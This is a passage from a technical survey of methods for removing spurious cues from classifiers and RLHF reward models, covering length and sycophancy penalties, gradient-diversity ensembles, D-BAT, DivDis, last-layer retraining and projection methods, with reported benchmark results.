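*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also separates the features that should determine the reward from those that shouldn't. It reports that its average scores on mathematical answers had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across length groups.

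### Flattery and formatting

The same penalties can be applied to any cue someone can label. To test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to training answers, placing it on the preferred answer 80% of the time. They sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The MMD penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and its conditional version to 19.8%. But the user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, so the test measures reliance on the phrase rather than willingness to contradict a mistaken user.

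The conditional version isn't always better. On film reviews where the topic predicted the sentiment, it lowered accuracy on reviews mentioning that topic from 73.9% to 57.6%, while the unconditional version raised accuracy to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Li and colleagues tested formatting bias by adding training pairs in which the preferred answer differed only in being bold or set out as a list. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%, yet an ordinary reward model preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought both close to the ideal 50%, at 51.2% and 52.0%. Deleting the added pairs worked about as well on this measure, but the model then did worse on general tests.

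Correcting two cues at once is harder. When 40% of the training pairs contained the flattering phrase, targeting sycophancy alone raised accuracy on adversarial pairs from 82.6% to 88.6%. Targeting both sycophancy and length resulted in 84.4% accuracy.

Newer work covers a wider range of cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, among other cues. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes tests for appeals to authority, assertiveness and sentiment, which are much harder to count.

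### Newer reward models and new side effects

Length bias persists, but its direction has changed in some models. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on correct answers to school mathematics problems, each written in a short version and a version almost three times as long. An older model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to avoid this, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

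Sycophancy has been harder to correct than length bias. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues corrected length bias with a simple change to the models' features, but the same approach to sycophancy also reduced agreement with users who were right.

Suppressing length can also push a policy towards another cue. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a fixed amount per token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Neither measure changed under the same training without the penalty. This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models tend to give confident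 answers higher scores anyway.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish this outcome from successful debiasing, because the damage appears only in the answers the policy generates after training. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers. They surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting the policy towards another.

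## Training a second network to differ from the first

Some bias cues, such as length, are easy to measure, but often nobody knows which cue a classifier is using. An ordinarily trained network can then serve as the biased model, because ordinary training tends to learn the easiest feature. A second network is trained to fit the same labels in a different way. Some methods compare what the two networks respond to in the training images, while others compare their predictions on unlabelled images. Neither comparison shows which network uses the intended signal rather than the bias cue, so someone has to choose between the networks afterwards.

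### Comparing input gradients

A classifier's *input gradient* lists how much its score would change after a small change to each number in the input. If altering the swamp changes the score for "frog" a lot and altering the frog hardly changes it, the gradient is large on the swamp. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers together and penalise pairs whose input gradients point the same way. For classifiers $g_i$ and $g_j$ and a training picture with features $h$, the similarity is

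$$\delta_{ij}(h)=\nabla_h g_i^\star(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j^\star(h),$$

where $g^\star$ is the score of the class that the classifier prefers. The full loss is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \delta_{ij}(h_k).$$

The first sum adds up the ordinary classification losses of all the classifiers, and the second adds up the similarities over all pairs of classifiers and all training pictures. The classifiers are small networks that can share one feature extractor, so training dozens of them takes little more computation than training one.

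A first-order approximation explains why the penalty should help. Near a training picture with features $h_k$, classifier $i$'s score for a picture with features $h$ is roughly $g_i(h_k)+(h-h_k)\cdot\nabla g_i(h_k)$. The first term is about the same for every classifier because they all have to fit the same labels. If their gradients differ, the second term differs too, and their answers diverge as pictures become less like the training data. Ordinary training already finds the simplest solution, so a classifier that differs from it will usually be more complex.

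The penalty favors gradients that point in opposite directions over orthogonal ones, because their dot product is lower, and only the classification loss counteracts this. Shrinking all the gradients also reduces a positive dot product, even if every classifier still uses the same feature.

### Four tiles of different difficulty

Teney and colleagues extended the MNIST-CIFAR test, in which networks classified images by the digit and not the photograph. Their collages have four tiles: a handwritten digit (MNIST), a house number (SVHN), a piece of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a small photograph (CIFAR-10). In the training data, each tile alone is enough to predict the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one tile informative and randomises the other three.

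The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best network on each test set. The networks in the first row were trained on collages where only the tile being tested was informative, so their accuracy shows what this small architecture can learn.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One informative tile | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary, 32 networks | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
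| Gradient penalty, 8 networks | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 32 networks | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 networks | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

All 32 ordinary networks used only the digit, whatever their random starting weights. With the penalty, most networks specialised in one tile, and some learned the photograph. Picking the best of many networks doesn't explain the improvement, because the best ordinary networks were picked the same way and stayed at chance on the other tiles. But the harder tiles needed many networks, and even the best of 96 on photographs got only about 60% of the way from chance to what the architecture can reach.

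### Biased photographs and the choice of a network

The collages have clearly separated features, which photographs do not. The Biased Activity Recognition dataset contains pictures of six activities. Its training pictures show each activity in a typical place, such as climbing on rock, and its test pictures show it somewhere else, such as climbing on ice. Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on features from a frozen image network, with these accuracies in per cent:

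| Training | Average network | All networks combined | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Penalty on the size of input gradients | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Penalty on the size of the scores | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Penalty on gradient similarity | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

The similarity penalty improved the best network by 2.2 points, but simpler penalties that don't compare networks improved it by 2.1. On this dataset, there is little evidence that the improvement came from making the networks differ.

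The results on PACS, the four-style collection used to test HEX, are somewhat better evidence. The best network averaged 84.2%, against 82.9% for the best ordinarily trained one. Teney and colleagues then used the network that did best on paintings to detect horses and people in another photograph collection. Its AUC was 79.7, compared with 74.6 for the ordinary network and at most 76.3 for the other penalties.

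The "best network" in these results is the one with the highest test accuracy. Choosing it requires labelled test data, so the figures are upper limits on what a user could achieve. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this and argue, like Mucsányi and colleagues, that the training pictures alone are not enough to identify the right network. Their method uses the unbiased reference in a separate selection step instead of in training. That step could use a small labelled sample from the target setting or an expert who looks at maps of the gradients. They also point out that researchers tend to publish methods that do well on test sets, so other papers' results involve some hidden selection too. This is a fair point about the comparison, but it doesn't help a user choose among 64 networks without labels.

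### Orthogonal gradients are not independence

A linear model's input gradient is its list of weights. The earlier example of two models with orthogonal weights and a correlation of 0.8 therefore shows that orthogonal gradients don't guarantee independence. Xu and colleagues, who derived the division formula, show that independence doesn't require orthogonal gradients either.

In a simplified version of their counterexample, let $c$ be how swampy the background is and $s$ how frog-like the animal is, with the two independent within each class. Suppose the input contains $x_1=c-s$ and $x_2=s$. The biased model's score is $c=x_1+x_2$, so its gradient is $(1,1)$. A main model that uses only the frog has the score $s=x_2$ and the gradient $(0,1)$. The two scores are independent within each class, but the dot product of their gradients is 1, so the penalty counts against the model we want. The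 score $x_2-x_1=2s-c$ has the gradient $(-1,1)$, which is orthogonal to the biased model's gradient even though the score still depends on the background.

In training, $2s-c$ would predict the label less well than $s$ if both features point to the correct label, so the classification loss might rule it out. Xu and colleagues construct a case where the loss can't rule out a classifier that depends on the cue. The biased model uses three numbers, and a classifier that reuses two of them is exactly as accurate as one that is independent of the biased model. Up to scaling, the gradients in their example are $(2,5,1,1,1)$ for the biased model, $(-1,0,0,1,1)$ for the classifier that reuses its numbers and $(0,0,0,1,1)$ for the independent one. The first two are orthogonal, while the dot product of the first and third is 2, so training with the penalty would favor the classifier that still depends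 on the cue.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) saw a similar failure in practice in *Agree to Disagree*. They used pictures that combine a 0 or 1 with a 7 or 9 and trained two classifiers with the gradient penalty. Neither classifier learned the harder digit well without losing accuracy on data like the training set. They attribute this to the many ways a network's gradients can be orthogonal while encoding the same information. This was a hard test of the method because it used only two classifiers, while Teney and colleagues used up to 96.

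Several variants compare other parts of the networks:

- One trains the main network so that its explanations, meaning maps of which parts of a picture influenced the answer, are orthogonal to those of a biased teacher. Input gradients are themselves a simple kind of explanation, so the counterexample is a warning here too.
- CosFairNet makes the main network's parameters dissimilar to the biased network's in the later layers. As Teney and colleagues note about weights in general, reordering a network's units changes its parameters without changing any of its answers.
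- Jeon and colleagues, in 2022, required orthogonal features across layers, to stop a network from relying on one kind of feature throughout. Orthogonal features can still be dependent, as with $V=U^2$.

### Disagreeing on unlabelled pictures

Comparing the networks' answers avoids these problems, because two networks that give different answers cannot be computing the same function. Both networks must give the correct answer on the training pictures, so the comparison needs other pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT (diversity by disagreement training), trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains a second to agree with the first on the training data and disagree with it on unlabelled pictures from elsewhere.

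D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. If some classifier is right on both the training pictures and the unlabelled ones, the first network's error on the unlabelled pictures can't exceed its largest disagreement on them with any classifier that fits the training data. Among the classifiers that fit, D-BAT searches for the one that disagrees most.

With two classes, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two networks give to "frog". If we drew one answer from each network independently, the answers would differ with probability $p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2$. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this probability,

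$$A=-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big],$$

and the second network minimises its classification loss on the training data plus $\alpha$ times the average of $A$ over the unlabelled pictures. If the first network gives "frog" 90%, the penalty is 1.71 when the second does the same and 0.20 when the second gives it 10%. If the first network is undecided, the penalty is $\log 2$ whatever the second one answers. The second network therefore feels no pressure on pictures where the first has no opinion. For more than two classes, D-BAT picks one network's preferred class and treats all the others as a single alternative.

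Suppose every training picture shows a frog in a swamp or a bird in the sky, and the unlabelled pictures show only birds in swamps and frogs in the sky. The first network uses the background to tell frogs from birds.

| Picture | Used for | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog in a swamp | Training, label "frog" | Frog | Frog |
| Bird in the sky | Training, label "bird" | Bird | Bird |
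| Frog in the sky | Disagreement | Bird | Frog |
| Bird in a swamp | Disagreement | Frog | Bird |

Only the answers of a network that recognises the animal satisfy both requirements. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two features that match perfectly in training, using colour and shape as their example. The unlabelled pictures include examples that the training data lack, in which the two features do not match.

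The proof assumes that the two features are the network's only inputs. If the unlabelled pictures all came from a night-time camera, the second network could disagree with the first on every one of them by reversing the background rule whenever a picture is dark, without learning anything about frogs. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when telling labelled and unlabelled pictures apart is easier than learning a new feature. They found that larger networks, which learn such rules more easily, needed smaller values of $\alpha$.

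### How well disagreement worked

The next table gives D-BAT's accuracy in per cent, first with unlabelled pictures from the test setting and then with unlabelled pictures from elsewhere. In the constructed datasets at the top, the cue matches the label perfectly in training. Camelyon17 has microscope images of tissue, some with tumours, and its test images come from a new hospital. Office-Home has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles.

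| Dataset | Ordinary | D-BAT, test setting | Ordinary | D-BAT, other setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digit and photograph | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

The ordinary scores for coloured digits differ because the second test used only five of the ten digits. In the "other setting" tests with two-part pictures, the unlabelled pictures still contained zeros and ones, but alongside objects from classes absent from training. For digits and photographs, the objects included frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks, and most of the gain disappeared.

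D-BAT clearly overcomes the preference for the simple feature in the constructed datasets. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the network with the higher accuracy on labelled validation pictures. For these datasets, the cues in those pictures were unrelated to the labels. The method therefore used some unbiased labels, but only to choose between the two networks and tune one weight.

The gain on Camelyon17 is harder to attribute to disagreement. The best value of $\alpha$ was one millionth, the smallest tested, which seems too small to force a network of this size to learn a new feature. The network, a ResNet-50, rescales its features using averages over each batch. Passing unlabelled images through it during training may have adapted those averages to the new hospital, which could raise accuracy without any disagreement. A run with $\alpha=0$ that still processed the unlabelled images would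 test this.

A user can average the networks' predictions instead of choosing one network. When the networks disagree, the average has low confidence, which is a useful sign that the input may be unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five classes of photographs, then tested them on pictures of other things. Most of the D-BAT groups' confidence scores on these pictures were below 0.7, while ordinary groups often gave scores above 0.9. On the five familiar classes, the D-BAT groups were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for the ordinary groups.

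### Independence instead of disagreement

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) requires independent answers rather than opposite ones, because a network that reverses every answer of the first still uses the same feature. Its method, DivDis, trains one feature extractor with two or more heads, which are separate final classifiers. All heads learn the training labels. On unlabelled pictures from the target setting, a penalty reduces the mutual information between the answers of each pair of heads. CMID also reduces mutual information, but separately within each class. A head that always gave the same answer on the target pictures would also have zero mutual information with the others, so a second penalty keeps each head's share of "frog" answers close to an expected value, usually the share in the training labels.

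DivDis requires marginal independence, but only on the target pictures, where the cue may be uninformative. When the cue is right half the time, the earlier limit of $1.5-r$ is 100%, so a perfect classifier satisfies the condition. If the target pictures include equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background, a head that uses the animal and one that uses the background agree on half of them, and their mutual information is zero. If one head copies or reverses the other, their mutual information is $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the maximum.

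DivDis then asks a person to label the target pictures on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default, though one was enough to choose the right head on MNIST-CIFAR. A person can also choose without target labels by looking at heat maps of the regions each head uses. On MNIST-CIFAR, one head's map covered the digit and the other's covered the photograph.

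They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the matching background. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and choosing the better one with target labels raised this only to 36.0%, so the selection step alone doesn't explain the result. Their implementation of Teney and colleagues' penalty, also with only two classifiers, reached 33.4%. On this dataset and a similar version of CelebA, DivDis with four target labels did better than two methods that used 128 labelled target pictures for further training.

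Results on the standard datasets are less consistent. When Lee and colleagues chose the settings using worst-group accuracy, DivDis scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT, the method that trains twice. When they used only average accuracy, which requires no cue labels, DivDis scored 81.0% and 55.0%, while JTT fell to 62.5% and 40.6%. DivDis is much easier to tune without knowing the cue, but 55.0% on CelebA is still a poor result.

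On Camelyon17, DivDis scored 90.4%, while the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data scored 86.7%. D-BAT scored 88.8% with unlabelled images from the same validation hospital. The standard deviations are 1.8 and 1.4 points, so these results don't show whether DivDis or D-BAT is better.

### Which unlabelled pictures each method needs

Pagliardini and colleagues object that mutual information is the wrong measure. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show only frogs in the sky and birds in swamps. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background then give opposite answers on every picture. Their mutual information is as high as it can be, so DivDis would penalise the pair it is meant to find.

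Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the D-BAT and DivDis penalties succeed on different kinds of unlabelled data. They analysed linear classifiers of points in a square, where one coordinate is the signal and the other is the cue. For both penalties, they trained the second classifier after the first. Let $r$ be the share of unlabelled examples in which the cue indicates the correct label. At $r=0$, D-BAT finds the signal, while the DivDis penalty gives a diagonal boundary that mixes signal and cue. At $r=0.5$, the DivDis penalty finds the signal, while D-BAT gives the exact reverse of the first classifier.

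The reversal follows from assuming that both classifiers are completely certain. The disagreement penalty is then infinite wherever they agree, and no amount of training data can outweigh it. If the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, the penalty is finite. Suppose the first network is certain, the unlabelled pictures include all four combinations equally, and the second network can set its answer for each combination freely. For a frog in a swamp, fitting the training data raises the second network's probability of "frog", while the penalty lowers it. The combined loss is lowest when that probability is $2/(2+\alpha)$, which is 67% for $\alpha=1$. The network loses confidence but still gives the right answer as long as $\alpha$ is below 2. This fits the earlier D-BAT results on two-part pictures, where the unlabelled test pictures were balanced and D-BAT still did far better than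 chance.

The mismatch still lowers accuracy. Benoit and colleagues varied $r$ on MNIST-CIFAR and confirmed that D-BAT did best at 0 and DivDis at 0.5. At other values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and neither changing the penalty weight nor adding classifiers made up for the loss. As $r$ approaches 1, both methods fall to chance accuracy because the unlabelled pictures then have the same perfect correlation as the training set.

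They suggest estimating $r$ and mixing the two penalties accordingly. If the first network relies entirely on the cue, $r$ is its accuracy on the unlabelled pictures, so labelling a small random sample of them would give a rough estimate. The labels collected for DivDis would not work, because DivDis selects pictures on which the heads disagree.

### Why differing is not enough

Even with suitable unlabelled pictures, a second network can differ from a biased one in many ways, most of them useless. Suppose two unlabelled pictures both show frogs, and three classifiers label them "bird, bird", "frog, bird" and "bird, frog". Any two of the classifiers agree on at most one picture, so they count as diverse, but none gets more than one picture right. Benoit and colleagues prove that for any number $n$ of unlabelled pictures, there can be $2n-1$ classifiers that all fit the training data and pairwise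 agree on at most half of the unlabelled pictures, with none of them doing better than guessing.

When these methods work, the network's inductive biases must therefore lead the second solution to use a sensible feature. Those biases depend on architecture and pretraining, and Benoit and colleagues found that both strongly affect the results. On Office-Home and a version of Waterbirds in which every background matches the bird, the second-best network scored 10 to 20 points below the best. No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do well. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%, compared with the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported.

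Training more classifiers didn't close the gap. D-BAT stayed at 57.1% on Waterbirds with anything from two to five classifiers, and DivDis moved between 48.4% and 51.7%. On the collages, the gradient penalty did better with more networks, but the collages had four separate features to find, while Waterbirds has essentially two. All these figures assume that someone picks the best classifier each time, so the results could be worse in practice.

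The best architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a training set with two cues that both matched the labels perfectly, one that a plain fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet18 tends to learn. They then trained D-BAT separately with two sets of unlabelled pictures. When the fully connected network's cue always pointed to the wrong label and the other cue was uninformative, the fully connected network scored 89.2% and ResNet18 scored 56.7%. When the cues' roles were swapped, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT works when the unlabelled pictures contradict whatever cue the first network learned, and a user who cannot name that cue has no direct way to collect such pictures.

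### Several hypotheses at test time

Recent work applies the same idea after a network is in use. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts a trained network to new, unlabelled inputs, usually by making its answers more confident. It changes only the layers that rescale the features. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that making a network more confident does not ensure a good solution. They ran one existing method, DeYO, five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The average uncertainty of the answers was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

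To fix this, they adapt several copies of the rescaling layers at once, train the copies to differ, and average their outputs. They tried encouraging differences in the outputs, the parameters and the input gradients, and report that using the gradients worked best. The printed formula for the gradient term has the wrong sign, so minimising it would make the gradients more alike. The text describes the opposite, so the error is probably only in the formula.

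Shamsi and colleagues report gains of 3 to 4% when the inputs contain mixed distortions and 2 to 3% when the network adapts to one image at a time. In the one-image test, however, averaging several copies of the network without training them to differ improved a vision transformer by 2.23% over DeYO. Most of the benefit in that test seems to come from averaging, which makes the result less dependent on chance variation between runs.

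Averaging the copies also means the user can't choose between them, as D-BAT and DivDis allow. It needs no labels, which suits a deployed network, and it works well against blur and noise, where every copy makes somewhat different mistakes. It works less well against a bias cue. If one copy classifies an image of a frog in the sky by its background and another by the frog's shape, their average favors neither class.

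## Removing bias directions from a frozen network

D-BAT and DivDis train new classifiers to find features that the first one doesn't use. Often the first network has already learned those features, but its last layer gives them too little weight. An image network turns a picture into a list of features, and its last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small dataset in which the cue is unrelated to the label. In such data, features that detect swamps don't help to predict "frog", so the new layer gives them little weight.

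Unlike division, this can recover a signal that the original network's answers ignored, provided the features contain it.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most research on frozen networks uses the same two image datasets. One of them, Waterbirds, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Its 4,795 training images show 3,486 land birds on land and 184 on water, and 1,069 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the images of each kind.

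In CelebA, where the label is blond hair and the cue is gender, the 162,770 training portraits include 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, while people with other hair colours are split fairly evenly between women and men. The cue is therefore more useful for classifying men than women. Predicting "not blond" for every man is right 98% of the time, but 24% of the women are blond.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DFR raises worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy falls from 97.3% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 91.3% on CelebA. The ordinary networks had evidently learned to recognise birds and hair colour well, even though their predictions often followed the cue.

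DFR needs cue labels to build the balanced dataset. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports large gains even when the retraining data contain few examples from the worst group, although it still uses cue labels to choose among models. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* examines why retraining on held-out data helps even when those data are as imbalanced as the training set. Its experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that fresh examples counteract *neural collapse*, the tendency of each class's features to cluster around a single point late in training.

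### Projecting out a direction

Retraining leaves the cue in the features and depends on the new layer to ignore it. *Null-space projection* removes the cue from the features themselves. A linear probe first learns to predict the cue from a picture's feature vector $z$. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, then

$$z' = z-(w^\top z)\,w$$

has no component along $w$. HEX's projection depends on the other pictures in the minibatch, but this one treats every picture in the same way.

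Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a new probe on the projected features and repeats the step until no linear probe can predict the cue. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) calls this goal *linear guardedness*. Linear guardedness is enough to stop a frozen network's last layer from using the cue, because that layer is also linear. A simpler alternative removes the direction between the average features of swamp pictures and those of sky pictures. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) calls this *mean projection*.

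Suppose a network has two features: $s$, which is 1 for frogs and −1 for birds, and $c$, which is 1 for swamps and −1 for sky. Its biased last layer computes $s+2c$. Removing the $c$ direction leaves only $s$, which classifies every picture correctly.

In practice, we have to estimate the direction from skewed data. If 90% of frogs are in swamps and 90% of birds are in the sky, the average features $(s,c)$ are $(0.8, 1)$ for swamp pictures and $(-0.8, -1)$ for sky pictures. Mean projection then removes a direction tilted towards the signal, leaving a multiple of $s-0.8c$.

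| Picture | Original score, $s+2c$ | True cue direction removed, $s$ | Tilted direction removed, $s-0.8c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog in a swamp | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Frog in the sky | −1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Bird in a swamp | 1 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Bird in the sky | −3 | −1 | −0.2 |

After the tilted projection, a new last layer can still classify all four kinds of picture. But frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, which make up 90% of the data, now score close to zero, so a little noise is enough to get them misclassified. Comparing averages within each class avoids the tilt, because frogs in swamps and frogs in the sky differ only in $c$. It requires labels for the cue or a good guess at them.

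A network can also store the signal $s$ and the cue $c$ in overlapping directions. Suppose its two features are $0.6s$ and $0.8s+c$. A probe with weights $(-0.8, 0.6)$ cancels the signal and recovers the background perfectly. Projecting out that direction leaves a multiple of $s+0.8c$, from which a new probe can still partly predict the background. Another round of INLP removes this as well, leaving neither the cue nor the signal. Removing the within-class difference instead leaves $0.6s$, a weaker signal without the background.

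Real networks have far more than two features, so each projection removes a smaller share of the information, but the problem remains. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that null-space removal can fail, and *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) notes the criticism that the removed directions encode more than the cue.

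### Estimating the cue from how examples cluster

Li and colleagues propose Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), which needs no cue labels. It assumes the cue is strong enough to pull bias-conflicting examples towards the wrong class. Suppose the cue feature is 2 in swamps and −2 in the sky, with the same 90% match as before. The average features $(s,c)$ are then $(1, 1.6)$ for frogs and $(-1,-1.6)$ for birds. A frog in the sky, at $(1,-2)$, is at a squared distance of 13.0 from the frogs' average and 4.2 from the birds', so NSF places it in the minority group of its class.

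If the cue takes the values $\pm B$ and is right with probability $\rho$, this works when

$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

At $\rho=0.95$, the cue needs to be only slightly larger than the signal ($B>1.05$), but at $\rho=0.6$ it must be more than twice as large. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker biases.

NSF next averages the two groups within each class, giving them equal weight. In the example, this gives $(1,0)$ for frogs and $(-1,0)$ for birds, which are the averages that balanced data would have. It then learns one linear map that moves every example towards its class's balanced average:

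$$t(z)=a\odot(z-b)+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ contain a scale and an offset for each feature, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The balanced average of the cue feature is zero for both classes, so the map shrinks that feature to zero and keeps the signal. Because it scales each feature separately, it can't remove a diagonal direction, as null-space projection can. If every feature mixes cue and signal, shrinking one shrinks the other. Finally, NSF trains a new last layer on the transformed features, drawing equally from the majority and minority groups.

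On Waterbirds, the map alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, equal sampling alone raised it to 86.9%, and the two together raised it to 91.4%. Equal sampling therefore achieves most of the combined gain without removing anything from the features. When Li and colleagues learned the map using random groups instead of the original two, worst-group accuracy was only 74.0%, so the choice of groups matters.

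NSF fits its map on the validation set. The standard Waterbirds validation set has each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so it may act as an unbiased reference even without cue labels. CelebA is a better test because its validation set is unbalanced, with men making up only 6% of the blond people. NSF reached 84.3% on CelebA, 4 points below DFR.

*ShortcutProbe*, by Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), uses the network's mistakes to find the cue. If the network labels both a frog and a bird "frog", their features probably share something that it wrongly associates with frogs. The method learns a small set of directions such that projecting a picture's features onto them is enough to produce the shared label. It then retrains the last layer to classify correctly from the full features but badly from the projections alone. This leaves the features unchanged, so a poorly estimated direction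 does not delete any signal.

### Projecting in both directions

If a network that recognises a cue has also learned about the class, removing everything it uses removes some of the class signal too, as with division. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, try to avoid this by also removing class information from the cue's features.

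They first need labels for the cue. An image-generating model splits each picture into a set of concepts, and a deliberately biased classifier learns to predict the class from them. The concepts that drive its most confident answers become the guessed cue. A frozen vision transformer then feeds two branches, each with its own small set of trainable inputs, or *prompts*. The class branch produces features $h_y$ and the cue branch produces features $h_a$, with linear classifiers $W_y$ and $W_a$ on top. If the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions a classifier $W$ uses, the projector that removes those directions is

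$$P(W)=I-BB^\top.$$

Each branch then predicts from features without the directions that the other branch's classifier uses:

$$\tilde h_y=P(W_a)\,h_y,\qquad \tilde h_a=P(W_y)\,h_a.$$

The two branches compute different features, so a direction that encodes the cue in one may not encode it in the other. The projection is therefore not guaranteed to help, and the results are mixed. The next table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. XRM is a separate method that supplies additional guessed groups, and MetaShift contains images of cats, usually indoors, and dogs, usually outdoors.

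| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed cue only | 85.6 | 84.4 | 75.9 | 87.2 |
| Guessed cue, cross-projection | 83.3 | 88.7 | 71.8 | 88.4 |
| Guessed cue, XRM groups | 86.9 | 88.9 | 81.6 | 91.3 |
| Guessed cue, XRM groups, cross-projection | 90.8 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 92.0 |

Without the XRM groups, adding the second branch and the projection lowered the average result on two of the four datasets, though the variation between runs is large enough to explain both drops. With the XRM groups, the same additions raised the average on all four, but by less than a point on two. The quality of the guessed cue seems to matter more, since replacing the guessed cue labels with the true ones, without XRM, raised the Waterbirds score from 83.3% to 90.4%. Zhao and colleagues also chose which version of each network to keep by its worst-group accuracy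 on validation data, which requires cue labels.

### Proposing a cue in one network and testing it in another

NSF can miss a cue if other differences between pictures obscure it in the network's features. CHORD (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*) also looks for candidates in other networks. For CelebA, it uses six networks trained on different data or for different purposes, including CLIP, plus a rescaled version of the main network's features. In each set of features, it divides every class into examples closer to their own class's average and examples closer to another class's average. It transfers only this division to the main network, so the sets of features don't have to match.

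Another network may separate the pictures by something that the main network never uses, such as whether a person wears glasses. CHORD therefore tests each division in the main network's features by fitting an NSF-style map to it. Among examples that were originally closer to the wrong class, it keeps those that return to their own class after the map. These are the likely bias-conflicting examples, and CHORD generally samples an example more often if it is kept for several divisions. It trains a new last layer on equal numbers of these and majority examples, then discards the other networks.

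CHORD scored 84.3% on CelebA using only the main network's division and 89.1% using all the divisions. Replacing the six other networks' divisions with random ones of the same size lowered the score to 75.3%, so those networks supply real information and the test does not screen out all bad proposals. When Li and colleagues added a single random division, the test raised worst-group accuracy from 77.1% to 83.4%, so it does screen out some.

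The table below compares worst-group accuracies in per cent. The cross-projection method uses a different underlying network, so its row is not directly comparable with the rest.

| Method | Cue labels it uses | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
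| NSF | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 |
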